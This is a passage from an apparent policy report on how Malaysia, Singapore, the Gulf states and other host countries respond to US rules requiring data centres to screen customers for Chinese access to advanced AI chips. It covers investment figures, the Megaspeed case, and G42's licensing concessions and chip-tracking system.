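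The United States would also find it easier to persuade other governments if it required its own data centres to screen customers. A government that the United States accuses of tolerating evasion can point out that its data centres must investigate customers whom an American data centre could serve without checking them.

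## Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia is the fullest example so far of how a host state reacts when the country supplying its chips demands customer checks. It has become South-East Asia's fastest-growing location for data centres, partly because Chinese companies went there to rent chips they could not buy. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 then named it one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Within about a week, the Malaysian government told operators to comply, opened an inquiry it had just ruled out, and advised operators not to serve seven blacklisted companies, but it has not promised to screen customers itself.

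### Why data centres came to Johor

Johor is the southernmost state of mainland Malaysia, and its capital faces Singapore across a strait about a kilometre wide. Singapore was already the region's main data-centre hub, but it has little land and makes most of its electricity from imported gas. Its government held back new data centres from 2019 to early 2022 and has since released capacity in small amounts. A 2024 plan offered at least 300 megawatts, while the projects Malaysia has approved could eventually draw almost 80 times as much.

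A company that could not build in Singapore could build in Johor and serve the same users. Data takes only about half a millisecond to travel through fibre to a site 50 kilometres away and back. Johor also has roughly 26 times Singapore's area.

Chinese demand added to this. The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced chips since 2022. Mustaffa (2026) writes in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that these companies reportedly leased computing power from South-East Asian data centres, where such chips could legally operate. A former manager of a Malaysian project told him that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance to fix the price, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The expected profit could outweigh the penalty for not using the power. This is one anonymous person's account, but it would help to explain why Malaysia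 has so much capacity on paper.

Johor would probably have grown quickly even without Chinese customers. Singapore's pause on new data centres began three years before the American chip controls, and American companies have also invested heavily in Malaysia. Lax customer checks can't have been much of an attraction at first, when hardly any country had strict ones. Johor's advantage for Chinese companies was that American chips could be exported there and Chinese companies could rent them.

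Johor approved 91.1 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 48.5 billion in the whole of 2024, according to Invest Johor's *Johor-Singapore SEZ’s RM68 Billion Fuels State’s Record Investment Haul as Interest Swells*. About three-quarters of the 2025 amount was for a special economic zone that Johor is developing with Singapore. These totals cover every industry, so they don't show how much of the investment was in data centres.

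### What Malaysia has at stake

In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, across 86 projects. That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved, Mustaffa reports. Malaysia has approved RM385.7 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (Latiff and Kok, 2026, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*), so nearly a third came in those nine months.

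The research firm DC Byte estimates that Malaysia has more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction in a group of South-East Asian countries that includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam (cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*).

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, some of which are still under construction, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in early November that the 117 had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is about one and a half times the IT power of all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list of the world's largest AI data centres, though much of the demand may never materialise.

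The investment figures also exaggerate what Malaysia would lose if the boom ended, because approved investment may not be spent and much of the money would go on imported chips. Construction work is more valuable to Malaysia than those imports, and data-centre projects helped its construction sector grow by 6% in the third quarter of 2026. The government would also find a slump hard to explain to voters, since the industry accounts for over a third of its approved investment.

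### A permit for moving chips

Before the American rule, Malaysia's policy was to control the movement of chips and leave their use to the companies that owned them. In June 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) looked into whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, after reports that a Chinese company had trained large language models in Malaysia on servers with Nvidia chips. The ministry also said that such servers were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act, according to The Star's *Miti on the lookout for legal breaches in AI chip probe* (2025).

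The ministry also said that data centres were free to make commercial decisions within Malaysian law, according to Human Resources Online's *MITI Malaysia clamps down on export control violations and illicit trade activities*. The government took "a neutral position on unilateral sanctions", but had advised companies to follow other countries' export controls where these applied to their international business, to avoid being sanctioned themselves. On this view, American export rules were a business risk for each company to manage, and the Malaysian state would help a foreign government that asked.

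A month later, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement of 14 July, required a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips, with immediate effect. It relied on the Strategic Trade Act's catch-all section, which covers goods not on the official control list. That section requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an item if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse it. The ministry said it was considering adding the chips to the list and that the permit would close a gap in the meantime.

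Malaysia's permit requirement was aimed at smuggling. A trader would need a permit to send Nvidia chips from Johor to China or to move them through a Malaysian port, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Johor and use them remotely without one. American export controls did not generally cover remote access at the time either.

The Star's *Chipping away at DC confidence* (2025) described Malaysia's permit as a quick move to contain the fallout from a possible American rule on South-East Asian data centres. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) also says the controls followed pressure from Washington.

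The ministry had shown similar caution about Chinese chips. In May 2025, after the launch of a private AI project involving Huawei, MITI's *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) stressed that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. A government preparing to defy Washington would have had reason to welcome the project, because it would need Huawei's chips.

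### Malaysia's response to the November rule

Malaysia was already under scrutiny when the American rule appeared. In the second week of November 2026, a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company, drew attention to the company's business in Malaysia. On 12 November, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they were bringing in.

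The minister said he wanted to ensure that companies importing restricted chips used them in Malaysia and did not re-export them. He had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, over allegations that it may have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". This was a reasonable description of Malaysian law, which restricted the movement of chips but not a data centre's choice of customers. But within days the American rule brought that choice under export controls, even when the chips stayed in Johor.

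The rule was public by the time South-East Asian markets opened on Tuesday 17 November. Shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI infrastructure, fell nearly 10%, and those of its parent company fell 8%. Shares in several companies that build data centres or supply them with electricity also fell. According to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026), five shares fell far enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling, in which traders bet that a price will fall within the day.

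These falls show that investors expected the rule to hurt, but they are a poor measure of what lax checks had been worth. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to most Malaysian operators, whoever their customers were, so even an operator with no Chinese business faced delays. The Megaspeed scandal had also unsettled the market the week before.

On 18 November Johari said operators should comply with the American rules, which he thought would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it had official details.

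By then Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, six days after the minister had said he had no plans to. Megaspeed denied the allegations and said it took its duties under American export law extremely seriously. But Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had traded or re-exported chips illegally, and would need to see shipping manifests before it could act. Manifests can help to prove smuggling, but not to trace customers who log in from abroad, because no chips are shipped to them.

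He also said that transactions with customers from outside the United States might require more know-your-customer checks by the American authorities. He apparently expected Washington to do the checking, or at least to decide what it should involve. But under the American rule, exporters and data-centre operators are responsible for much of the work.

On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Malaysia's ministry responded the same day, 24 November local time, saying the country's investment agency, MIDA, would tell all data-centre operators about the listing and advise them not to host the seven entities, lease space to them or provide them with services.

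Reports differ on how firm the warning was. Malaysiakini called it an order in the headline of *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026). Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, describes an advisory, and the ministry's own word was "advising". The ministry also said it would act against anyone who had broken the law, but ignoring advice is not in itself an offence. Even so, few operators who need more American chips would want to keep a blacklisted tenant after such a warning.

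The notice went further than the American blacklist, which mainly restricts the American goods a listed company can receive. A company that cannot lease space or buy services will also struggle to use the chips it already has. Malaysia could do this easily because the United States had already named the companies. Customer screening is harder because someone must find such companies before they are listed.

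### What Anwar said on 1 December

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December how far Malaysia would cooperate. His answer was about investment and the production of chips, but The Straits Times' headline, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), could easily suggest that he had accepted the November rule for American data centres and rejected it for Chinese ones.

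Anwar said that, under an American condition, chips that American companies produce in Malaysia "cannot be exported to other countries except the US", subject to existing agreements. Malaysia was prepared to accept this, but "we will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold". If the conditions meant that companies from China and other countries were "not allowed to invest here and produce chips for their own markets", he said, "we do not agree with that".

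Anwar did not say in his speech whether a data centre in Johor may rent American chips to a Chinese company, or who should check. The November rule restricts which chips enter Malaysia and who can use them, but it does not stop a Chinese company from building a chip factory there. Anwar had concerns about the rule and had raised Malaysia's position with President Trump in Manila. But he rejected a different restriction in the speech, so it is not evidence that Malaysia refuses to screen customers.

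He explained that he would accept the condition on American companies because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He named Nvidia and Google as important investors, and said Google had undertaken a $15 billion project in the country. If China imposed a similar condition on its own companies, he said, that would be a matter for those companies and not for Malaysia's government. The ministry took a similar position in June 2025, when it left foreign export rules to the companies they affected.

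### Light checks, or no checks to begin with?

Malaysia may have profited from light checks until others forced it to stop. The timing of its actions supports this view. The permit rule of 2025 came under American pressure, the proposed monitoring law followed the Megaspeed scandal, and the notice about the seven entities came within a day of the blacklisting. The strongest evidence is the inquiry into Megaspeed's unit. The minister saw no law to apply on 12 November but was investigating by 18 November, and the most obvious change between those dates was the American rule.

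Malaysia also knew about the issue by June 2025, when reports had appeared of a Chinese company training models on Nvidia servers there. The government had more than a year to ask operators who they were running such chips for, but it chose a permit that did not restrict this business. It had a financial reason not to investigate, since Chinese customers were helping to fill the data centres.

Malaysia may never have seen screening as its job. A Malaysian ministry said in 2025 that it was neutral on other countries' sanctions and that data centres could choose their own business within Malaysian law. Neither Malaysia nor the United States had a general rule against renting chips to Chinese companies, so it would be odd to say Malaysia failed to enforce one.

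The second explanation seems better for the years before November 2026, because the government's statements were consistent and its officials do not appear to have advertised an absence of checks to investors. The first explains why Malaysia acted whenever Washington threatened it. The two are compatible, because a government that considers screening someone else's responsibility has little reason to start until inaction starts to harm it. Malaysia could therefore serve as a compute haven for Chinese companies without having planned to.

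Whether Malaysia stays out of customer screening depends partly on its proposed monitoring law. Johari said on 12 November that the law would require developers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips. Officials could use this information to notice if chips disappeared and to work out which sites were large enough to exceed the American threshold for Chinese customers. But the proposal did not mention a list of customers or their owners. If the final law adds one, Malaysia will have accepted part of the work of screening. Otherwise, officials will still have to trust operators about who rents the chips.

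Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get American licences for their Chinese business, and this deadline should be another test of Malaysia's enforcement. Malaysia could publicly support the rule but do little to find operators who ignore it. It could then keep its American chips and some of its Chinese customers, at least until the American government noticed.

### Which customers Malaysia can least afford to lose

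Malaysia publishes approved investment by country of origin, which gives a rough idea of how much it depends on each side. The table combines figures from Mustaffa and two Xinhua articles, *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) and *Malaysia's approved investments ease 0.2 pct to 22.83 bln USD in Q1* (2026).

| Origin of approved foreign investment | January–March 2026 | January–September 2026 | Share of the nine-month foreign total |
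|---|---|---|---|
| United States | RM10.1 billion | about RM60 billion | 28% |
| China | RM10.1 billion | about RM38 billion | 18% |
| Singapore | RM6.7 billion | about RM38 billion | 18% |
| All foreign investors | RM56.2 billion | RM212.3 billion | 100% |

The United States was the largest investor over the nine months, but Japan led in the first quarter with RM21.5 billion, when the United States and China were level. A single project can change the ranking. One the size of Google's $15 billion investment (about RM61 billion) would match all the American investment approved in the nine months, although it might be approved in stages.

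These figures appear to cover all industries, not just data centres. The Singaporean share may also include Chinese money, since many Chinese companies have set up offices in Singapore. If all of it were Chinese, China's total would be RM76 billion, more than the American total. That assumption is extreme, but the table probably does understate Malaysia's dependence on China.

An investor's nationality is also a poor guide to who rents the chips. An American company may build a site in Johor and serve customers from all over Asia, while a Malaysian operator may have mostly Chinese tenants. The former manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. Chinese companies could therefore matter much more as customers than the 18% suggests.

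The worked example for host states can also be applied to Malaysia's choice of whether to cooperate. Suppose Chinese companies provide half the value of its data-centre business and would all leave if Malaysia complied. After administrative costs, again set at 2% of the value of hosting, Malaysia would keep 48% of that value. If it refused, it would keep all of it unless the United States cut off its chips. Malaysia would do better by refusing if the chance of a cut-off were below 52%.

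This changes if the United States also carries out its threat to restrict imports, because electronics make up roughly two-fifths of Malaysia's exports. If a cut-off cost Malaysia trade worth as much as its whole data-centre business, Malaysia would gain from refusing only if the chance of a cut-off were below 26%. If the lost trade were worth five times as much, that threshold would fall to about 9%. The chance would surely be higher than that for a country Washington has already singled out.

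Malaysia would also probably lose less than half of its business by complying. The American rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and industry sources told Mustaffa that some Malaysian data centres run cloud services for social media and online shopping. Small Chinese customers may stay below the threshold, and operators can apply for licences for the others. Malaysia can probably keep a good part of its Chinese business if operators can tell exempt uses from others.

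China is still investing in Malaysia. During Anwar's visit to Shenzhen for a summit in November, Malaysia obtained indicative investment proposals worth RM9.2 billion from Chinese companies, according to The Star's *Malaysia draws RM9.2bil in indicative investment proposals from China* (2026). The proposals are non-binding and do not necessarily involve data centres, but they help explain why Anwar defended Chinese investment in parliament while his trade minister was telling operators to follow American rules. Malaysia is trying to keep all its Chinese factories and as many Chinese customers as Washington will accept.

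Lenders may do some of the screening before the government does. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that funders had become more selective, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply, could struggle to raise money. Analysts at MBSB Bank expected licensing and customer checks to take longer for sites that rely on Chinese AI customers or rent out chips through opaque arrangements. A bank that asks for a list of tenants before it lends would give operators a strong reason to keep one, although the bank would care more about losing its money than about how customers used the chips.

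Hashim (2026), in *Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitmen pelabur ke Malaysia*, reported on 6 December that US chip curbs had not weakened investors' commitment to Malaysia, including in data centres. It was far too early to tell, because the rule had taken effect less than three weeks earlier and companies rarely abandon half-built sites that quickly.

### Singapore's reputation as a trusted hub

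Singapore is small, rich and very well governed, traits that Dharmapala and Hines's research links to tax havens. It has too little land and electricity to become a haven for very large data centres. But a company can sign contracts in Singapore and put its chips in another country, much as a company with an office in a tax haven can have its factories elsewhere.

In February 2025 Singapore said that customers with operations there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip sales, but that only 1% was delivered there. Large companies often buy through an office in one country and have the goods delivered to another, so the gap does not prove that anyone diverted chips. But Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips that companies there buy.

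Many Chinese companies have also opened offices in Singapore, or moved their legal home there, to reduce their exposure to tension between China and the United States. Latiff and Kok call this "Singapore-washing". Under the November rule, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group still counts as Chinese, but a company that moves its top-level headquarters to Singapore may not, even if its founders and most of its engineers stay in China. An operator in Johor would then see a Singaporean customer and might ask fewer questions because of Singapore's excellent reputation.

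Singapore's trade and communications ministries defended that reputation in a joint statement early on 17 November, within hours of the rule's release. "We take our international reputation seriously", they said, adding that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, including export controls. The ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and asking the American authorities how it would work.

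The statement was firmer than anything Malaysia had said in 2025 about foreign sanctions. But a government can disapprove of evasion without undertaking to enforce another country's rules, and the ministries did not announce a duty to screen customers. Singapore still has a strong incentive to cooperate, because it earns little from any one company that rents out chips in Malaysia and would risk a great deal by protecting a suspicious operator. Banks, technology companies and foreign governments deal with Singapore because they trust it. Its economy has also benefited from the AI boom, which it cited in August 2026 when it raised its growth forecast for the year from 2–4% to 4.5–5.5%.

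American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore is working with the United States on enforcement while the inquiry continues. About 17 months after officials from the two countries inspected the company together, neither had announced a result. A complex criminal inquiry can take that long, but a customer who rents chips can finish training a model in a few months.

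The case also shows how a business can operate across several countries so that no single regulator can oversee all of it, even if none is especially lax. Megaspeed's headquarters are in Singapore, its local unit operates in Malaysia, its chips come from an American company and the suspected users are Chinese. The Malaysian minister initially thought the company might simply be using its own chips, so he had no law to apply. Singapore could examine the company's contracts and accounts, but it could not inspect a building in Johor. The United States could trace the sale of the chips, but it needed help from both countries to find out who used them. Nussbaum's imaginary offshore firm relied on a similar division between countries.

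Malaysia says it is now working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling. Joint inquiries would help more if they also covered rental contracts, because Malaysian officials could then compare the chips at a site with the customers in the Singapore company's records. Both governments would have to share commercial information that companies usually keep secret, and Singapore's business model depends partly on protecting that secrecy for honest customers.

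### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the other three countries on the American list, have been less prominent in the response. On 17 November, Latiff and Kok reported the Singapore government's position but quoted no official from these three countries. A government's silence in the first days of a complicated foreign rule is weak evidence of whether it will cooperate.

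Thailand has more reason to respond than Indonesia. In February 2026 it had 42 data centres with 3,400 megawatts of IT capacity and about 750 billion baht ($22.6 billion) of investment, about a quarter of what Malaysia has approved since 2021. The United States has also blacklisted at least one entity in Thailand in connection with Megaspeed, so Thai operators will probably have to answer similar questions about their tenants. Indonesia's data-centre market was worth $2.81 billion in 2025, though market size is not directly comparable with investment.

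Brazil is far from the South-East Asian companies at the centre of the Megaspeed case, but its operators need the same licences for advanced chips. If Chinese customers leave Johor, all three countries could offer them data-centre space only under similar American conditions. Unlisted neighbours such as Vietnam and the Philippines would avoid only some of these conditions.

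## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and electricity for very large data centres but depend on American companies for advanced chips. They should therefore be among the host states most willing to accept customer checks in exchange for those chips. The Emirates has made major concessions since 2023. G42, its leading AI company, has dropped its Chinese partners and agreed to let American officials monitor its data centres. G42 may now have to become an American company by April 2027 to keep buying chips freely. Saudi Arabia's bargain is newer, and fewer of its terms are public.

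### What the Gulf offers

The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *The New AI Corridor* that the Gulf states have abundant energy, state capital, and empty land where planners can design a campus and its power supply together. The Gulf states also build quickly, which is why the Emirates came near the top of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ranking of places to put a data centre.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. That is about a third of the combined IT power of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the Emirates (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the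 unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). A signal takes only about 0.03 seconds to travel that distance and back.

The two states can also pay for much of the data-centre construction themselves, so cautious lenders have less influence over them than over most host countries. The Emirates has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and funds in the region have reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Demand is less certain than funding. Morgan Lewis expects early demand to come mainly from governments and companies in the region, because global cloud companies already have better-connected hubs elsewhere.

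### G42 drops its Chinese partners

American officials had long worried that China could obtain advanced technology through the Gulf. G42 was an obvious concern because it had Chinese partners and was politically important. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was dropping its Chinese AI partners because of America's technical lead. "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain", he said of the Chinese, according to Fortune (2023). G42 was already working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, so the choice made commercial sense as well as pleasing the American government.

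Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, after G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the deal let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

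Microsoft, an American company, thus became one of G42's inspectors. It knows how data centres work and has a reputation to protect, but it has also invested $1.5 billion in G42.

### From the May 2025 agreement to the first chips

Two days before the governments announced the campus, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips the Emirates could buy. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee say the country could receive three or four times as many without the cap.

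In October 2025 the US administration reportedly approved chips for a limited set of companies in the Emirates, but not yet for G42. The company responded that it had "gold-standard" security to keep chips from reaching China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi government-backed AI company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each approval covered roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed. That many chips could reach the reporting threshold in President Biden's order in less than ten weeks.

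These were small quantities compared with the companies' plans. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. TNW puts the American-Emirati partnership's limit at 500,000 chips a year. Commerce approved about 6% or 7% of these totals, which kept the companies dependent on its next decision.

The first advanced chips reached the Emirates in May 2026, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026).

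### The exemption of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the United States began letting certain buyers in the Emirates import advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these buyers as Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Emirati state-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify automatically. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

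G42 and Core42 received only a temporary exemption, which expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep it. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW reports that G42 declined to comment.

In explaining the change, Commerce praised the Emirates' export controls and mentioned that an American export control officer works there. It also cited the country's investments and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Good checks on customers were therefore only part of why the Emirates got easier access.

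Saudi Arabia did not get a similar exemption, so exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips there.

### Data centres in a war

Iran responded to the strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in September Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, in a video with a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

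Six people told Reuters that the Emirates is revising its AI data-centre plans (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected the country to spread the data centres over several sites instead of building one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

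The war weakened the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, which had been one of its main attractions. A former American diplomat called the war an "economic earthquake" for the region. Even so, Nvidia said in October that its plans there "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Morgan Lewis expects some delays in 2026 and a recovery by 2027.

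The revised plans could also complicate oversight. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and underground buildings would be harder to measure from satellite pictures, although their cooling systems would still have to release heat above ground.

The largest projects were at very different stages in late 2026:

| Project | Planned size | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | Government revising the layout, according to Reuters' sources |
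| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 |
| Humain and Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | First phase due in late 2026, larger ones from mid-2027 |

The Humain figures come from Hancock (2026), *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. For the Emirates, the embassy gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts for the whole campus in 2026. But in late October G42 still expected only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

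Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in total and says it is on schedule. In September 2026 it hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, that would pay for about 66 megawatts. The Gulf could one day host a large share of the world's AI compute, but in 2026 most of the capacity planned there had not been built.

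### Which conditions are public

The two governments have published some of the conditions on chip sales to the Gulf but described others only vaguely. A few are known mainly from press reports.

| Condition | Applies to | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger customer checks, with compute only for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Abu Dhabi campus | Official announcement, May 2025 |
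| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 and Humain | Official statement, November 2025 |
| Become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again | G42 and Core42 | July 2026 rule |
| Regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments | Approved Emirati organisations | Emirati ambassador's statement, May 2025 |
| Tracking of chips and the work they do | G42 | Statements by G42 and officials |
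| Removal of Huawei equipment | G42 | Press reports |
| An end to AI ties with China | The Emirates | Press reports |

In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce did not specify the security and reporting requirements. It said only that the Bureau of Industry and Security was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. The statement does not mention Chinese equipment or clients, so it is unclear how far Humain has had to avoid them.

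*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes what the Emirates calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical security and cybersecurity rules for organisations that buy controlled American technology. G42 is building its version to American standards, including a widely used federal catalogue of security controls (Middle East AI News, *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*).

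G42 announced the tracking system in February 2026 and calls it a common operating picture. It is meant to check where chips are and use cryptography to follow every piece of work on a cluster, so that American officials can see whether anyone is breaking export rules. This is far more intrusive than the usage checks Egan and Heim proposed. Many governments would refuse to let a foreign power see so much, but the Emirates has advertised the system as a reason to trust the country.

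### How a licence differs from a shared regime

The Gulf conditions apply to named companies or particular sales, whereas a screening regime would apply the same rules to every large provider in a member state. If another Emirati company bought chips from China, or chips too weak to need an American licence, G42's promises would not bind that company.

Licence conditions are also easier to change. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the Trump administration has kept many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks, but negotiates them country by country or case by case. This is quicker than agreeing a treaty and lets officials ask more of a buyer they distrust. But they can also relax the terms in return for something unrelated to screening, such as help in a war.

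Congress could tighten the terms just as easily. In November 2026 Senator Chuck Schumer urged it to pass several bills on chip controls, partly because of a scandal at Nvidia unrelated to G42. G42 has to keep satisfying one government, instead of meeting a published standard as a company in a shared regime would.

That government also receives the information. If someone used a Gulf data centre to train a model that threatened India or France, those countries would have no right under the licence to see the customer records. The United States could decide case by case whether to share them.

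The July exemption shows another weakness of this approach. Shipments to G42 no longer need licences, so Commerce cannot attach new conditions to each one. It can still remove the company from the approved list or refuse to renew its status in April 2027. General rules on how buyers use chips still apply, presumably including the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers.

If G42 became American, the United States would control both the operator and the supply of chips, while the Emirates would control only the territory. Washington could then enforce its orders more easily. But this would not necessarily lead to broader screening, which the United States does not generally require at home.

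These deals could still lead to a shared arrangement. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, and G42 presented its tracking system as a model for the other members. At the group's second summit, 35 countries signed a statement on AI. But according to Almheiri, they committed to innovation, research and resilient supply chains, which falls well short of requiring them to check customers.

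### Evidence on compliance

When researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, visited one of G42's data centres, G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this. But CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* questions whether commercial security in either the UAE or the United States will be enough against hackers who work for governments. A tour can also reveal more about a data centre's physical security than about its customers.

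American officials have been more enthusiastic. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that the tracking system could give policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

The tracking system was less advanced than this praise suggested. After a meeting with Emirati officials in March, the State Department described G42's Regulated Technology Environment as operational, but said the company and its partners were still "exploring" the tracking system (Bloomberg, 2026, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*). The embassy later described it as a pilot.

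A finished system could show that the chips were still in Abu Dhabi and which account had used them, but someone would still have to find out who was behind the account. It would cover only G42's clusters, not those that American companies run in the Emirates or that Humain runs in Saudi Arabia.

The timing of the exemption is harder to defend. The United States let G42 buy chips without a licence about two months after the first advanced chips arrived, which was too soon to learn much about how the company would supervise customers on a large cluster. The favourable evidence also comes mostly from G42, its investors and officials who support the deal, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the company has kept its promises.

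### Supervised hosts or favoured buyers?

Supporters of the deals think access to chips has led countries that might have become havens to accept supervision. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) argues that clear security standards encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese. G42's history partly supports this argument. The company gave up Chinese suppliers and accepted foreign audits without any treaty, and the Emirati ambassador now says "We are not hedging" about American technology.

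Critics think the Emirates bought easier export terms. Shortly before President Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family. Avdeev puts the promised investment at $500 million. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commerce said in the July 2026 rule that it intended to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

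Helberg denied that there was a trade, saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW stresses that there has been no finding of improper conduct. The delays also suggest that money did not settle everything, since G42 waited until November 2025 for its first approval. American companies waited too, because before July 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI needed licences that could take months.

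Both sides may be partly right. The Emirates accepted checks it would probably not have chosen, and its wealth and military help probably made the United States less demanding afterwards. A poorer host country might have to accept the same checks without getting the exemption.

How long the bargain lasts depends partly on the alternatives to American chips. In the worked example for host states, a state that accepts screening keeps 78% of the value of hosting, so refusing checks and losing American chips would leave it better off only if other chips let it earn more than that. Huawei has reportedly tried to sell AI chips to the Emirates, but it makes far too few to replace Nvidia at this scale. If the Emirates refused checks, they would also lose the American companies that are supposed to use the campus.

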